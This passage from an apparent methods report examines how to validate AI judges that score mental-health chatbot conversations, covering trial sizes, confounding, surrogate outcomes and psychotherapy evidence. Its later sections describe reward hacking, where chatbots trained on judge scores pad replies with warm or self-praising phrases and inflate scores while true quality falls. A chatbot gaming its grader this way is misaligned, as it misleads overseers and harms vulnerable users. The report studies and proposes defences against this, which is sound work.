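| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

No participant in the trial by Luettgau and colleagues reported harmful or distressing content. By the rule of three, the true rate for similar conversations could still be as high as 1 in 770. At that rate, if each of the roughly 800 million people the researchers estimate use GPT-4o had one such conversation, about a million would report such content. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 would require a trial 13 times as large, with about 30,000 users and no reports. A single report among *n* users would raise the upper bound to about 4.7 ÷ *n*,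 or roughly 1 in 6,300 for 30,000 users.

The bound applies only to people like those in the trial. Kuta and colleagues excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment, which protects participants but leaves out some of the people most likely to come to harm. The bound also covers only harm that the researchers can observe, and a user in crisis may not fill in the second questionnaire.

The rule also works only for harms that researchers can attribute to the chatbot case by case. Depression worsens in many people who have never used a chatbot. If 7% of people deteriorate anyway, a trial would need about 11,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 8%. To detect one extra case in 10,000 users, the trial would need about 100 million people in each group.

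No trial will be that large, so researchers have to study groups in which harm is more common. If a chatbot harms 1 in 100 of its heaviest or most vulnerable users in a recognisable way, following 300 of them gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Such a study needs close monitoring and staff who can step in, as staff did in the Therabot trial.

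## Testing whether the judge's scores predict outcomes

To test whether a care judge's scores predict outcomes, researchers need judge scores and measured outcomes for the same users. Without the scores, a trial can show that a chatbot helped people but not whether the judge would have picked it as the better chatbot. Researchers can score the conversations people happen to have and see whether higher scores go with better outcomes, or randomly assign people to a chatbot that the judge scores high or one that it scores low. The first design is much cheaper, but its results are easier to misread.

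### Correlating scores with later change

A developer could run the first design as follows.

1. Recruit users who agree to share their conversations, and have them fill in a questionnaire such as the PHQ-9 before they start.
2. Let them use the chatbot as they normally would. Have the judge score the conversations without access to the questionnaires.
3. Average the scores for each user, because the outcome belongs to the person and not to any single conversation.
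4. Repeat the questionnaire after an interval fixed in advance, such as four weeks, and include people who have stopped using the chatbot.
5. Calculate the correlation between users' average scores and the change in their questionnaire results, adjusting for where they started.

The main problem is confounding, where a third factor affects both the score and the outcome. Users with more serious problems have conversations that give a chatbot more chances to make mistakes. In this invented example, half of 400 users have mild problems and half have serious ones.

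| Users' problems | Judge's score | Users | Improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | High | 160 | 96 (60%) |
| Mild | Low | 40 | 24 (60%) |
| Serious | High | 40 | 12 (30%) |
| Serious | Low | 160 | 48 (30%) |
| All | High | 200 | 108 (54%) |
| All | Low | 200 | 72 (36%) |

Users with similar problems were equally likely to improve whatever their conversations scored. But across all 400 users, those with high-scoring conversations were 18 percentage points more likely to improve, because most of them had mild problems. A developer who switched to a higher-scoring chatbot because of that gap would not improve users' outcomes.

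Confounding can also make good care look harmful. *Machine Learning Approach to Identifying Empathy* found that, on two of the three empathy scales, higher ratings of helpline counsellors' empathy went with a higher suicide risk in their callers (correlations of 0.31). This is probably because counsellors tried harder with the callers who worried them most, not because empathy put callers at risk.

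In the same calls, higher empathy correlated with lower distress at the end (−0.41 and −0.44 on two of the scales). Empathy may have calmed the callers, but a caller who calms down also makes the counsellor sound more effective. The same problem arises whenever a care judge reads the user's messages. If a user writes "thanks, I feel much better", the judge may raise its score because of the improvement the score is supposed to predict.

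Adjusting for the starting questionnaire removes only the part of the confounding that the questionnaire measures. Psychotherapy researchers have a similar problem, since patients influence how their therapists behave. According to *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care*, this is one reason some researchers recommend rating therapists in standardised role-plays. Simulated users can serve the same purpose for chatbots, because every chatbot then gets the same users. But simulated users have no outcomes, so a second step with real people is still necessary.

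### How many users a correlation needs

The number of users needed to detect a correlation *r* is approximately:

*n* = ((1.96 + 0.84) ÷ artanh(*r*))² + 3

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the correlation if it exists. Artanh puts correlations on a scale where their sampling error is roughly constant, and it barely changes small correlations. For a correlation of 0.1, *n* is (2.80 ÷ 0.1003)² + 3, or about 780 users.

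| True correlation | Users needed |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 85 |
| 0.2 | about 190 |
| 0.1 | about 780 |
| 0.05 | about 3,100 |

Halving the correlation roughly quadruples the number of users. This matters because errors of measurement make correlations look smaller than they are, an effect called attenuation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the score × reliability of the outcome)

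Here reliability is the share of the variation in a measurement that reflects real differences between people. Suppose the true correlation is 0.2, and the reliability is 0.6 for the judge's scores and 0.8 for the outcome measure. Researchers should then expect to observe a correlation of 0.2 × √(0.6 × 0.8), or about 0.14. They would need about 400 users to detect this correlation, instead of the 190 needed for a correlation of 0.2.

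A reliability of 0.8 may be too high to assume when the outcome is a change in questionnaire score, because subtracting one score from the other removes much of the real variation and keeps the errors from both. Suppose each score has a reliability of 0.9, the spread is the same both times, and the two scores correlate at 0.8. The reliability of the change is then (0.9 − 0.8) ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 0.5. The observed correlation falls to 0.11, and the study needs about 650 users.

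Testing only one chatbot can shrink the correlation further. If its conversations vary half as much in quality as those across the whole market, a true correlation of 0.2 across the market will be about 0.1 within that chatbot, even with perfect measurement.

Collecting more conversations from the same people helps only by making each person's average score more reliable. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) links 187,093 donated conversations to a depression questionnaire, but the conversations came from 766 people. The sample size for correlating users' scores with their outcomes is therefore 766, slightly too small to detect a correlation of 0.1.

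### Assigning users to a high-scoring or a low-scoring chatbot

Random assignment removes this confounding. The steps are:

1. Have the judge score several chatbots, or several versions of one, on the same simulated users. Choose two with clearly different scores, both of which clinicians consider safe enough to offer.
2. Assign users at random to one or the other without telling them which scored higher.
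3. Have the judge score the real conversations too, to confirm that the gap persists outside the simulation.
4. Measure outcomes for everyone assigned, including those who gave up after a day.
5. Compare the two groups' average outcomes, and count how many people in each got clinically worse.

Detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between the groups requires about 2 × (2.80 ÷ *d*)² users per group. For a difference of 0.2, that is about 390 users per group, or 780 in total. This total matches the earlier figure because, with two equal groups, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations is equivalent to a correlation of 0.1.

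In practice, however, the two designs need different numbers of users. Suppose a user's outcome improves by 0.1 standard deviations for every standard deviation increase in the judge's score. Two chatbots whose average scores are one standard deviation apart would then differ in outcome by only 0.1 standard deviations, and the trial would need about 3,100 users. Choosing chatbots whose average scores are as far apart as safety allows reduces that number.

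None of the chatbot trials described so far used this design. For example, the trial by Luettgau and colleagues passed every participant's replies through the same harm filter, so it had no low-scoring group.

*Therapist facilitative interpersonal skills and training status* (Anderson, Crowley and colleagues, 2015) is a precedent with human therapists. The researchers recruited doctoral students as therapists and sorted them into groups with high and low interpersonal skills. Candidates first filled in a questionnaire about their social skills, and only those in the top or bottom quarter continued. They then watched eight short films of actors playing difficult clients and replied aloud as if they were the therapist. Two clinicians rated the replies for qualities such as warmth, persuasiveness and hopefulness. Therapists had to score well on both tests to join the high-skill group. The ratings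 took several more weeks, so the researchers at first grouped therapists by the questionnaire alone. Two therapists in the high-skill group turned out to have below-average ratings, and the researchers moved them to the low-skill group although both had already begun seeing clients.

The researchers chose 23 therapists this way. About half were training in clinical psychology, and the rest came from subjects such as biology and history. Forty-five students with diagnosable problems each had up to seven sessions with a therapist assigned at random within the study's groups. Clients of the high-skill therapists improved more across five outcome measures taken together, and significantly more on three of them. Clinical training made no detectable difference.

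The film task resembles the way developers score chatbots on simulated users, so the result is encouraging for that method. But the study was small and sorted therapists mostly by the questionnaire. Regrouping two therapists partway through weakened the random assignment. The analysis excluded the seven people who dropped out, six of them assigned to low-skill therapists and one to a high-skill therapist. The main test treated the 45 clients as independent, although most shared a therapist with another client.

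That last problem is worse for chatbots. A trial with 3,000 users and two chatbots can show which chatbot is better for people, but it compares only one high scorer with one low scorer. The better chatbot may have done better because it was quicker, funnier or less tiring to read. Using one underlying model with two sets of instructions removes some of these differences. Repeating the trial with other pairs is more convincing, and companies that already assign users to different versions at random could do this by adding a questionnaire.

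### The judge as a surrogate

A developer who relies on a judge's scores because outcomes take too long to measure is using those scores as a surrogate for outcomes. Medicine has long used surrogates, sometimes with bad results.

In the 1980s, doctors often prescribed drugs to suppress extra heartbeats in heart attack survivors, because survivors with frequent extra beats were more likely to die and the drugs reliably reduced the beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether the drugs also saved lives. It selected patients whose extra beats had responded to a drug, then randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%).

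Extra beats did correlate with death, but both can result from damaged heart muscle, which the drugs did not repair. The drugs could also cause fatal rhythm disturbances. Someone who tracked only the extra beats would have concluded that the treatment was working.

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out conditions that a surrogate has to meet. Applied to a care judge and a choice between two chatbots, they are:

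1. The choice of chatbot affects the judge's score.
2. The choice of chatbot affects users' outcomes.
3. The judge's score predicts users' outcomes.
4. Among users whose conversations got the same score, the choice of chatbot makes no further difference to outcomes.

Correlating scores with later change tests only the third condition. The heart drugs met the first three conditions but failed the fourth, assuming the second includes effects in the wrong direction. Patients died more often on the drugs than their suppressed heartbeats would have predicted, so the drugs must have affected survival in a way that the heartbeats didn't reflect.

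A chatbot could fail in the same way. Suppose that users whose conversations score 7 out of 10 improve by 2 points on a wellbeing scale with one chatbot and by 1 point with another. The second chatbot may be doing something that the judge's scores don't reflect, such as keeping people up late talking, even though each conversation could read well on its own.

The fourth condition is hard to establish. A trial that is too small can miss a remaining difference. Comparing users with equal scores also undoes part of the random assignment, because a weak chatbot may reach a score of 7 only with easy users. Researchers therefore often look across many trials. If pairs of chatbots with larger gaps in scores consistently have larger gaps in outcomes, a developer has some reason to trust the score for the next pair. If the two gaps are unrelated, a correlation between individual users' scores and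 outcomes is no reason to choose the higher-scoring chatbot.

### What psychotherapy researchers found

Psychotherapy researchers have compared ratings of sessions with patients' outcomes for decades. Their findings give some idea of how strongly a care judge's scores might correlate with outcomes.

Therapist empathy predicts client outcomes fairly well. Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2018), in *Therapist empathy and client outcome*, pooled 82 samples with 6,138 clients and found a correlation of 0.28 between empathy and outcome (95% interval 0.23 to 0.33). Fluckiger (2018) reports a correlation of 0.278 for the alliance between therapist and client, meaning their bond and their agreement on what to work on, and 0.275 for alliance in internet therapy. A correlation of 0.28 accounts for only about 8% of the variation in outcomes.

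How well ratings of a therapist's empathy predict outcomes depends on who does the rating. In the 2018 review, ratings by clients, observers and therapists all predicted outcomes better than tests of empathic accuracy, which measure how well a therapist can tell what a client is thinking or feeling. An earlier version of the review, by Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2011), identified clients' and observers' ratings as the better predictors. *Perceived Psychotherapist's Empathy and Therapy Motivation as Determinants of Long-Term Therapy Success* cites two meta-analyses as evidence that patients' own ratings predict success better than anyone else's.

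*Patients' and Clinicians' Perceptions of Clinician-Expressed Empathy in Advanced Cancer Consultations* found the same contrast between patients and clinicians. Patients' ratings of their clinician's empathy were related to how their anxiety changed during the visit, but clinicians' ratings of their own empathy were not. The two sets of ratings correlated at only 0.12.

Clients' ratings may seem to predict outcomes better than they do, though. The same person often reports both the therapist's empathy and their own symptoms, so a hopeful mood can make both reports more positive. Clients who are already recovering may also think more kindly of their therapist. A care judge is closest to an outside observer, so it avoids the first problem but lacks any knowledge that only clients have.

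Ratings of technique have predicted outcomes less well. Adherence is how far a therapist uses the methods a treatment prescribes, and competence is how skilfully the therapist uses them. *Therapist Adherence/Competence and Treatment Outcome* (Webb, DeRubeis and Barber, 2010) found almost no relationship between either of them and outcomes. *Associations between treatment adherence-competence-integrity (ACI) and adult psychotherapy outcomes* (Power, Noble and colleagues, 2022) updated the analysis with 62 studies. It separated ordinary studies from those that accounted for differences between therapists, some of whom get better results than others whatever methods they use. The table gives the correlations with outcome, and an asterisk marks the statistically significant ones.

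| What raters scored | Webb and colleagues | Power and colleagues: ordinary studies | Power and colleagues: studies allowing for therapist differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adherence | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Competence | 0.07 | 0.17* | 0.03 |
| Integrity (adherence and competence combined) | – | 0.15* | 0.23* |

The drop in the figure for competence from 0.17 to 0.03 suggests that good therapists may earn high ratings and get good results for separate reasons. This is tentative because the second figure comes from seven studies with 517 patients, and its interval runs from −0.15 to 0.21. The figures for integrity come from three studies each, which defined integrity differently.

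These averages also combine very different results. Competence predicted outcomes best in cognitive therapy and in treatments for anxiety, but it correlated negatively with outcomes in treatments for addiction. An earlier meta-analysis of cognitive behavioural therapy, which Power and colleagues cite, found a correlation of 0.38 for depression. A judge that predicts outcomes for anxious users may therefore fail to predict them for users who drink too much, even if it applies the rubric equally well to both groups.

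Power and colleagues suggest two reasons why the true relationships may be stronger. Many older studies counted particular actions or used generic checklists instead of validated measures of skill. Clinical trials also train and monitor their therapists so closely that the therapists differ little from one another, which weakens any correlation.

In *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective*, Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2023) found virtually no relationship across 43 samples between how well therapy worked and empathic reflections, in which a therapist puts a client's feelings back into words ("it sounds as if you felt betrayed"). They argue that what matters is whether a reflection is well timed and whether the therapist adjusts when the client corrects it. This is the most direct warning for care judges, because a judge that gives credit for each reflection would be counting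 something that doesn't predict recovery, although empathy as a whole does.

### Judges compared with an outside measure

A limited search found no study that tests a care judge's scores against users' later wellbeing. The closest data come from a study of 766 people's ChatGPT histories, in which a model labelled conversations for signs such as loneliness, support seeking and flattering replies. But the study compares people with more and fewer symptoms of depression at one point in time, and it describes its labels as exploratory and not clinically validated. The same kind of data could support the first design if researchers added a second questionnaire some weeks later and used a validated judge.

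**Sales conversations.** The closest test of the method comes from a Chinese matchmaking service that sells subscriptions to parents seeking partners for their adult children. In *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 score 60 conversations between parents and human sales staff on seven qualities, and compared the scores with whether the parents paid.

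| Quality scored by the judge | Correlation with purchase |
|---|---|
| Finding out what the parent needs | 0.368 |
| Pacing (knowing when to press on or pause) | 0.354 |
| Empathy | 0.178 |
| Accuracy about the product | 0.156 |
| Handling objections | 0.143 |
| Consistency with the brand | 0.138 |
| Remembering earlier parts of the conversation | 0.018 |
| Weighted total | 0.272 |

Only the first two qualities remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The total did worse than either because it included scores that had little to do with buying. When the researchers gave pacing 40% of the weight and dropped memory, the total's correlation rose to 0.351. They had chosen those weights using a separate pilot, which makes the improvement more credible, but they haven't tested them on conversations collected afterwards.

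The study doesn't show that empathy is irrelevant, even to sales, because with 60 conversations the 95% interval around the correlation of 0.178 runs from slightly below zero to about 0.41. A care developer can reuse the study's method of checking each part of a rubric separately, but not its weights.

The pilot illustrates confounding. It had only 14 cases and mixed human and AI conversations. The conversations that led to a sale had lower average scores than the rest, so higher scores seemed to predict failure. But human sellers, whom the researchers had picked from successful cases, made all three sales, while the AI scored well on memory and made none. In the larger sample, which had only human sellers, higher scores went with more sales.

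Chen and colleagues say that raising a score might not raise sales. Parents who already want to buy are easier to talk to, and the judge may score their cooperation as good pacing by the seller. The judge also scored the same conversations that led to the purchase, so its scores were not forecasts of a later outcome.

The choice of outcome is also a problem. In one set of sales conversations that ended in a purchase, half of the parents lost trust after paying, and 43% mentioned a refund. A judge validated against purchases could reward the pressure that these parents came to resent. A care judge validated against whether users return to a chatbot would carry the same risk.

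**Crisis counselling.** *Adapting from Downturns* (Nguyen, Olson and colleagues, 2026) used a judge to score conversations from Crisis Text Line, where trained volunteers support people in distress by text message. The researchers wanted to predict which volunteers would improve with experience, so they needed a measure of how well each conversation had ended. Gemma 2, a small open model, read the last six turns and gave a score from 1 to 5. High scores meant the texter seemed calmer and supported, and low scores meant the texter was still distressed or had left abruptly.

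The researchers checked the judge's scores against a sign of disengagement in the conversations. When a texter stops replying, volunteers send standard phrases such as "haven't heard from you", which a simple rule can detect. The judge's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.47 with this signal. Of the disengaged conversations, 94% scored 3 or lower, compared with 48% of all conversations in the researchers' main dataset, so the judge was detecting disengagement. One of the researchers also compared 50 pairs of conversations whose scores differed by at least 2 points and agreed with the judge on 47.

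Leaving a crisis conversation abruptly is a real event that carries risks, so it is a better check on the judge than another person's opinion of the text. But it doesn't test prediction, because the judge was given the end of the conversation, where the volunteer's unanswered check-in would usually appear. The judge was detecting a disengagement that had already happened, and nobody measured how the texters were the next day. The researchers also point out that a texter may disappear because their phone has died.

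The platform assigns texters to volunteers at random, so it is a promising place to try the second design. Volunteers' average scores over 25 conversations correlated at 0.45 with their averages over another 25. With random assignment, this suggests that the scores reflect the volunteers as well as the texters. By the Spearman-Brown formula, an average over all 50 conversations would have a reliability of about 0.62, close to the 0.6 in the attenuation example.

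Researchers could sort volunteers by the judge's scores on one set of their conversations, then compare what happened to the texters in another set. The outcome would have to come from outside the transcript. Nguyen and colleagues mention the platform's follow-up surveys as a possibility if enough texters answer them.

### Acting on clinical standards before outcomes are known

Clinicians may object that many standards of good care have to be adopted before such studies exist. If a user hints at suicide, a chatbot should ask about it directly and help the person reach someone. No ethics committee would let researchers randomly assign people to a chatbot that ignores the hint, and suicide is so rare that even a very large trial would probably not detect a difference. If every standard needed outcome evidence first, chatbots would have no standards for the conversations in which mistakes do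 the most harm.

Good care depends on more than outcomes. A chatbot that lies to a user about a diagnosis has treated that person badly even if the lie improves their PHQ-9 score. And some advice, such as telling a person with bleach in an eye to rinse it, rests on knowledge that nobody needs to test again with a chatbot.

On the other hand, CAST showed that accepted practice with a plausible rationale can kill people. The near-zero correlations for adherence also suggest that following a treatment manual more closely does little for the average patient. Standards for human clinicians may not suit chatbots, since users may feel dismissed when a chatbot gives them a helpline number, even if the same referral would seem caring from a therapist.

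The adherence findings are weaker evidence against crisis standards than they appear, because they come mostly from trained therapists who were all following a treatment to some degree, over weeks of therapy. We can infer little from them about what happens when a chatbot misses a suicidal hint altogether. Failing to ask a user about suicide when necessary could also lead to a death, whereas an unnecessary question might annoy them. A judge that enforces a crisis standard is worth using now, provided nobody presents its scores as evidence that users recover.

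The case for waiting is stronger when a rubric rewards validation, open questions or a warm tone on the grounds that these make people feel better over time. Researchers can test that claim with ordinary users at little risk, and the result for empathic reflections suggests that the findings may be surprising. Even in a crisis, researchers can compare two approaches that clinicians accept, such as giving a helpline number at once or asking two questions first, and count how many users then contact someone.

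## Using the judge in training and keeping it valid

A judge can pass every check against clinicians and still become unreliable once developers train a chatbot on its scores. Those checks use replies that chatbots wrote before being trained on this judge. Training then shifts the chatbot towards whatever the judge scores highly, which includes both better replies and replies the judge overrates by mistake. A mistake that was rare in the test set can become common within a few hundred training steps.

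### How training enlarges a small bias

Suppose a judge grades replies correctly, except that it adds 0.3 points for every warm phrase, such as "that makes so much sense". Each of these phrases makes a reply 0.1 points worse, because the user has to read past it. In the test set, the number of warm phrases has a standard deviation of one, and the rest of the replies' quality has a standard deviation of one point. The judge's scores then correlate with true quality at 0.96, which is high enough to pass a typical validation study.

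During training, the chatbot can raise its score by asking better questions, which is hard to learn, or by adding phrases, which is easy. This is what happens if it adds ten phrases and changes nothing else:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Warm phrases per reply | 1 | 11 |
| True quality | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Judge's score | 5.3 | 7.3 |

Researchers call this reward hacking or over-optimisation. *RubricArmor* (2026) traces the evidence to a 2023 study by Gao and colleagues, in which training on a learned score eventually lowered the quality the score was meant to measure.

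*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. Noise does little lasting harm in training because it favours no particular kind of reply, whereas bias consistently favours the same kinds. A correlation with clinicians' ratings can't separate bias from noise, so two judges with the same correlation may have very different effects in training.

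The researchers then deliberately introduced a bias by training a small model, Qwen3-4B, on HealthBench conversations with a bonus for replies that contained blessing phrases. The model began exploiting the bonus at about step 68. Its final HealthBench score was 43.2, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without the bonus, so the bias removed nearly all the improvement. A model trained with a bonus for replies that praised themselves scored 36.1, lower than before training.

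These bonuses were large, each worth 0.5 on a scale where the researchers counted a score above 0.5 as success. Even so, the model failed to exploit the bias in two of the eight combinations of bias and task. It tended to find a bias later when the rewarded feature was more common in poor replies than in good ones, as self-praise was. Warm phrases probably accompany good care more often than poor care, so a chatbot might find a bias toward them early.

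### Better judges and incomplete rubrics

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical questions, using one of two judges to mark which rubric criteria each reply met. On the untrained model's replies, the GPT-4o-mini judge agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 83% of criteria, and the GPT-OSS-120B judge on 92%.

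During training, the researchers tracked the criteria that the judge newly marked as met. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of these that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65%, so by the end the judge was wrong about most of the new progress, although it had been right about most criteria before training. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

Many of the errors came from two-part criteria, where the judge gave credit when a response met only one part. In a care rubric, "asks about suicidal thoughts and offers a crisis line" would have this weakness, and splitting it into two criteria would help.

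Even with the better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, training made the model's replies longer, less relevant and less accurate, though more complete. When the panel of three models compared replies using the rubric, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the medical questions. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded including something, and little of it penalised errors or padding.

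No clinicians compared these replies, so the panel may have misjudged which were better. Still, the result suggests a risk with care rubrics that list things to include, such as validation, a coping technique and a referral. A chatbot could put all of them in every reply, whether or not the user needs them. The VERA-MH rubric is less exposed to this problem because a single serious fault determines the rating on a dimension.

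### What happened in TherapyGym

*TherapyGym* offers a fuller test because experts rated the chatbot after its training. Its judge uses the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS), which covers skills such as setting an agenda for the session. A therapist who sets no agenda scores 0 on that skill. Agreeing on specific problems with the patient earns a 4, and a 6 also requires setting priorities and keeping to them.

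The project tested its judge on 116 dialogues and found an average Spearman correlation of 0.56 with experts. The project's two experts had an average correlation of 0.58 with each other on the 23 dialogues they both rated, so the judge agreed with an expert about as well as another expert would. The project compares its 0.56 with 0.59, the scale's reliability in an earlier study of human therapists. That comparison supports the same conclusion, but it is weaker because the two figures are different statistics.

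A judge whose scores correlate at 0.56 with one expert's ratings could still be substantially biased. If one expert's ratings have a reliability of 0.59, the attenuation formula puts the judge's correlation with the average of many experts at 0.56 ÷ √0.59, or about 0.73. The square of 0.73 is 0.53, so the experts' average leaves nearly half of the variation in the judge's scores unexplained. That variation could be harmless noise, or it could include biases that training would exploit.

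The training worked as follows.

1. Qwen3-4B played the therapist in a ten-turn conversation with a simulated patient, built from one of about 13,000 profiles.
2. It had four conversations with each patient, and the judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, graded all four.
3. The reward combined the scores for nine skills and subtracted 0.1 for each safety violation.
4. Each update made the model more likely to respond as it had in the conversations with higher rewards.

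The judge graded 17,920 conversations this way, about 150 times as many as in the test set. The whole run would cost roughly $700 at public prices.

It's unclear how much the safety violations counted. The published formula adds the nine skill scores, each divided by six, so one violation would count for less than one point on a single skill. Elsewhere the paper describes the reward as an average, in which case one violation would count for more than five points.

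After training, the experts rated 20 conversations from each version of the model without knowing which version produced them. A clinician from outside the project rated 10 from each.

| Measure (0 to 1) | Rated by | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy skills | Judge | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| Therapy skills | Experts | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| Therapy skills | Outside clinician | 0.19 | 0.69 |
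| Safety violations | Judge | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| Safety violations | Experts | 0.38 | 0.20 |

The experts confirmed almost the entire gain in skills. They were co-authors, but the outside clinician found an even larger gain. The researchers also tried to fool the judge by inserting therapy jargon into 320 sessions or making the replies longer, and neither change raised the scores. But they thought of these tricks themselves, and they acknowledge that training may produce subtler ones.

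The safety results are less reassuring. After training, the experts' rate corresponds to about 16 violations out of a possible 80 (four in each of 20 conversations), and the judge's to about 10. The difference could be chance, but the judge had been overcautious in its original test, with 68 false alarms and 10 misses, whereas after training it found fewer violations than the experts. Reporting only the judge's figures would have overstated the improvement.

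The project also trained a version of the chatbot without the safety penalty. Its therapy skills improved almost as much as with the penalty, but rewarding skill alone did not make it safer. The judge gave this version a violation rate of 0.43, slightly higher than the untrained model's.

A more welcome side effect of training was a rise in the judge's score for guided discovery, from 0.11 to 0.75. The project had left this skill out of the reward because its experts disagreed about it. Only the judge rated the skill, so the rise isn't yet evidence that clinicians would see an improvement.

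All the patients in these tests were simulated. The experts' ratings show that the chatbot improved at what the scale measures, but competence ratings have only weakly predicted how human therapists' patients fare.

### When the chatbot grades itself

Mahmoud and colleagues trace the use of rubrics in training back to Constitutional AI, in which a model critiques its own drafts against the same principles in every conversation.

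Self-critique can catch slips, such as leaving out a crisis line, when a principle directs the model to check for them. But if the model doesn't identify something as a problem, it will neither avoid it in the draft nor flag it in the critique. In Nadia's case, the principle might be "support the user's relationships with other people". A model that treats cutting off contact as healthy boundary-setting could check its draft against that principle and approve it.

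Suppose 100 of 1,000 drafts are harmful, half because of slips and half because of blind spots. A separate judge that catches 80% of both kinds leaves 20 harmful replies. If self-critique catches 80% of the slips but none of the blind spots, it leaves 60. Training on the self-corrected replies would reduce the slips further but reinforce the blind spots. Models also tend to judge their own replies leniently, so self-critique would leave more than 60.

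Using a different model as the judge helps only if it makes different mistakes. In the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each kind of error were almost the same. Both models come from OpenAI, so models from different companies may make less similar errors. Developers can test for shared blind spots by having clinicians read a random sample of the drafts that self-critique left unchanged.

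### Catching the problem during training

Some remedies change the reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out randomly chosen criteria at each training step, so that the chatbot never trains on the same rubric twice. This should make it harder to exploit a flaw in one criterion, but it wouldn't remove a preference for warm wording that affects every criterion. Developers should keep the criteria for serious harm at every step, given what happened in *TherapyGym* without the safety penalty.

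Other remedies detect the problem, which developers can't do from the training judge's score alone. With GPT-4o-mini, that score kept rising until about the end of training, even after the panel's score had peaked. Developers therefore need a second measure that plays no part in training. A different judge can cheaply grade every saved version of the chatbot, and clinicians can rate a few. Adding users' thumbs-up ratings would not be enough, since people often approve of replies they later regret.

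Comparing early and late replies directly also helps. Wang and colleagues built an AI agent that searched the training logs for changes in style, and it found when the exploitation began in all six cases. Monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six. A person could do a simple version of this by reading 30 replies from the start of training next to 30 from the end, and would easily notice something like eleven warm phrases in one reply.

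### From test conversations to real users

A judge can also lose accuracy even when it isn't used in training, because real users differ from the ones in its test. In the VERA-MH study, clinicians rated how realistic the simulated users were from 1 to 5. The median was 4 for how the users presented their problems and 3 for how they communicated. The main complaint was repetition, and Bentley and colleagues have since changed the simulation to reduce it.

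A more serious problem for the judge is that the simulated users often didn't hide their distress as instructed. Clinicians' ratings of how openly users disclosed their risk matched the instructions only 36.5% of the time. A developer who counts the user profiles might therefore overestimate how well the test covers vague hints. The clinicians' ratings of the finished conversations are a better guide to what the judge has been tested on.

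Real usage data can make simulations more realistic. In August 2026, Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an evaluation of 77 model variants in more than 50,000 simulated conversations about suicidal thoughts, psychosis and mania. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised information about how people use ChatGPT and Claude for mental health support, which Transluce used to make its 157 simulated users more realistic. More than 30 clinical experts helped define and validate the 14 behaviours that its judges looked for.

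The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of the relevant conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Many of the remaining problems arose when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task, such as helping with a story about suicide that seemed to be about the user. A judge validated mostly on the blatant failures of older models may therefore be untested on the borderline cases that newer models produce.

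Transluce also compared the models that developers access directly with the consumer apps built on them. Apart from banners directing users to resources, the apps were not generally safer. The judge should receive everything the user sees, including these banners. Otherwise, it may fail a chatbot for not giving a crisis line that was already on the user's screen.

Even a large general test set can include too few conversations of a given kind to validate a judge on them. RAND's *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* counts only about 15 conversations about suicidal crises and 3 about psychosis in HealthBench. A judge that graded all of these correctly could still have a true error rate as high as 18% on suicidal crises and 63% on psychosis.

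The total also depends on what counts as a mental health conversation. RAND identified 332 in HealthBench, while *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) found 610 in the same 5,000 conversations. Both teams checked their selections with human reviewers, so *HealthBench-Psych* probably used a broader definition. Developers should therefore report the number of test conversations on each topic, not just the total.

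### When to check the judge again

Bentley and colleagues call for new validation as VERA-MH changes, and RAND recommends repeating analyses as models, graders and settings change. A developer needs to decide in advance which changes require a new check.

| Change | Why the old result may not hold | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| New judge model, or an update to the current one | The same rubric can produce different verdicts | Regrade conversations that clinicians have already rated, then have clinicians rate some new ones |
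| New chatbot, or more training on the judge's scores | The chatbot may make mistakes that the test set didn't include | Have clinicians rate new conversations with that chatbot |
| Changed rubric | The clinicians' old ratings answer different questions | Have clinicians and the judge apply the new rubric to the same conversations |
| New group of users | They may describe problems differently or face different risks | Have suitable clinicians rate conversations with those users |
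| No known change | Users and topics can shift gradually | Check a smaller sample every three months |

The VERA-MH study had no simulated users under 18, so a company that opens its chatbot to teenagers can't rely on the study's result. If another company hosts the judge, it may update the judge without notice, so the developer should use a fixed version where possible and regrade the same 100 conversations every week to detect changes.

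### Which conversations to sample

A random sample of real conversations contains few harmful ones, and a sample of flagged conversations excludes any harmful ones the judge missed. A developer needs to sample both flagged and passed conversations and weight the results correctly.

Suppose a chatbot has 100,000 conversations in a month, and the judge flags 2,000. Clinicians read 200 of the flagged conversations and 800 of those that passed, all from users who have agreed to let clinicians read them.

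| Judge's verdict | All conversations | Read by clinicians | Found harmful | Estimated harmful in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,000 | 200 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Passed | 98,000 | 800 | 4 | 490 |

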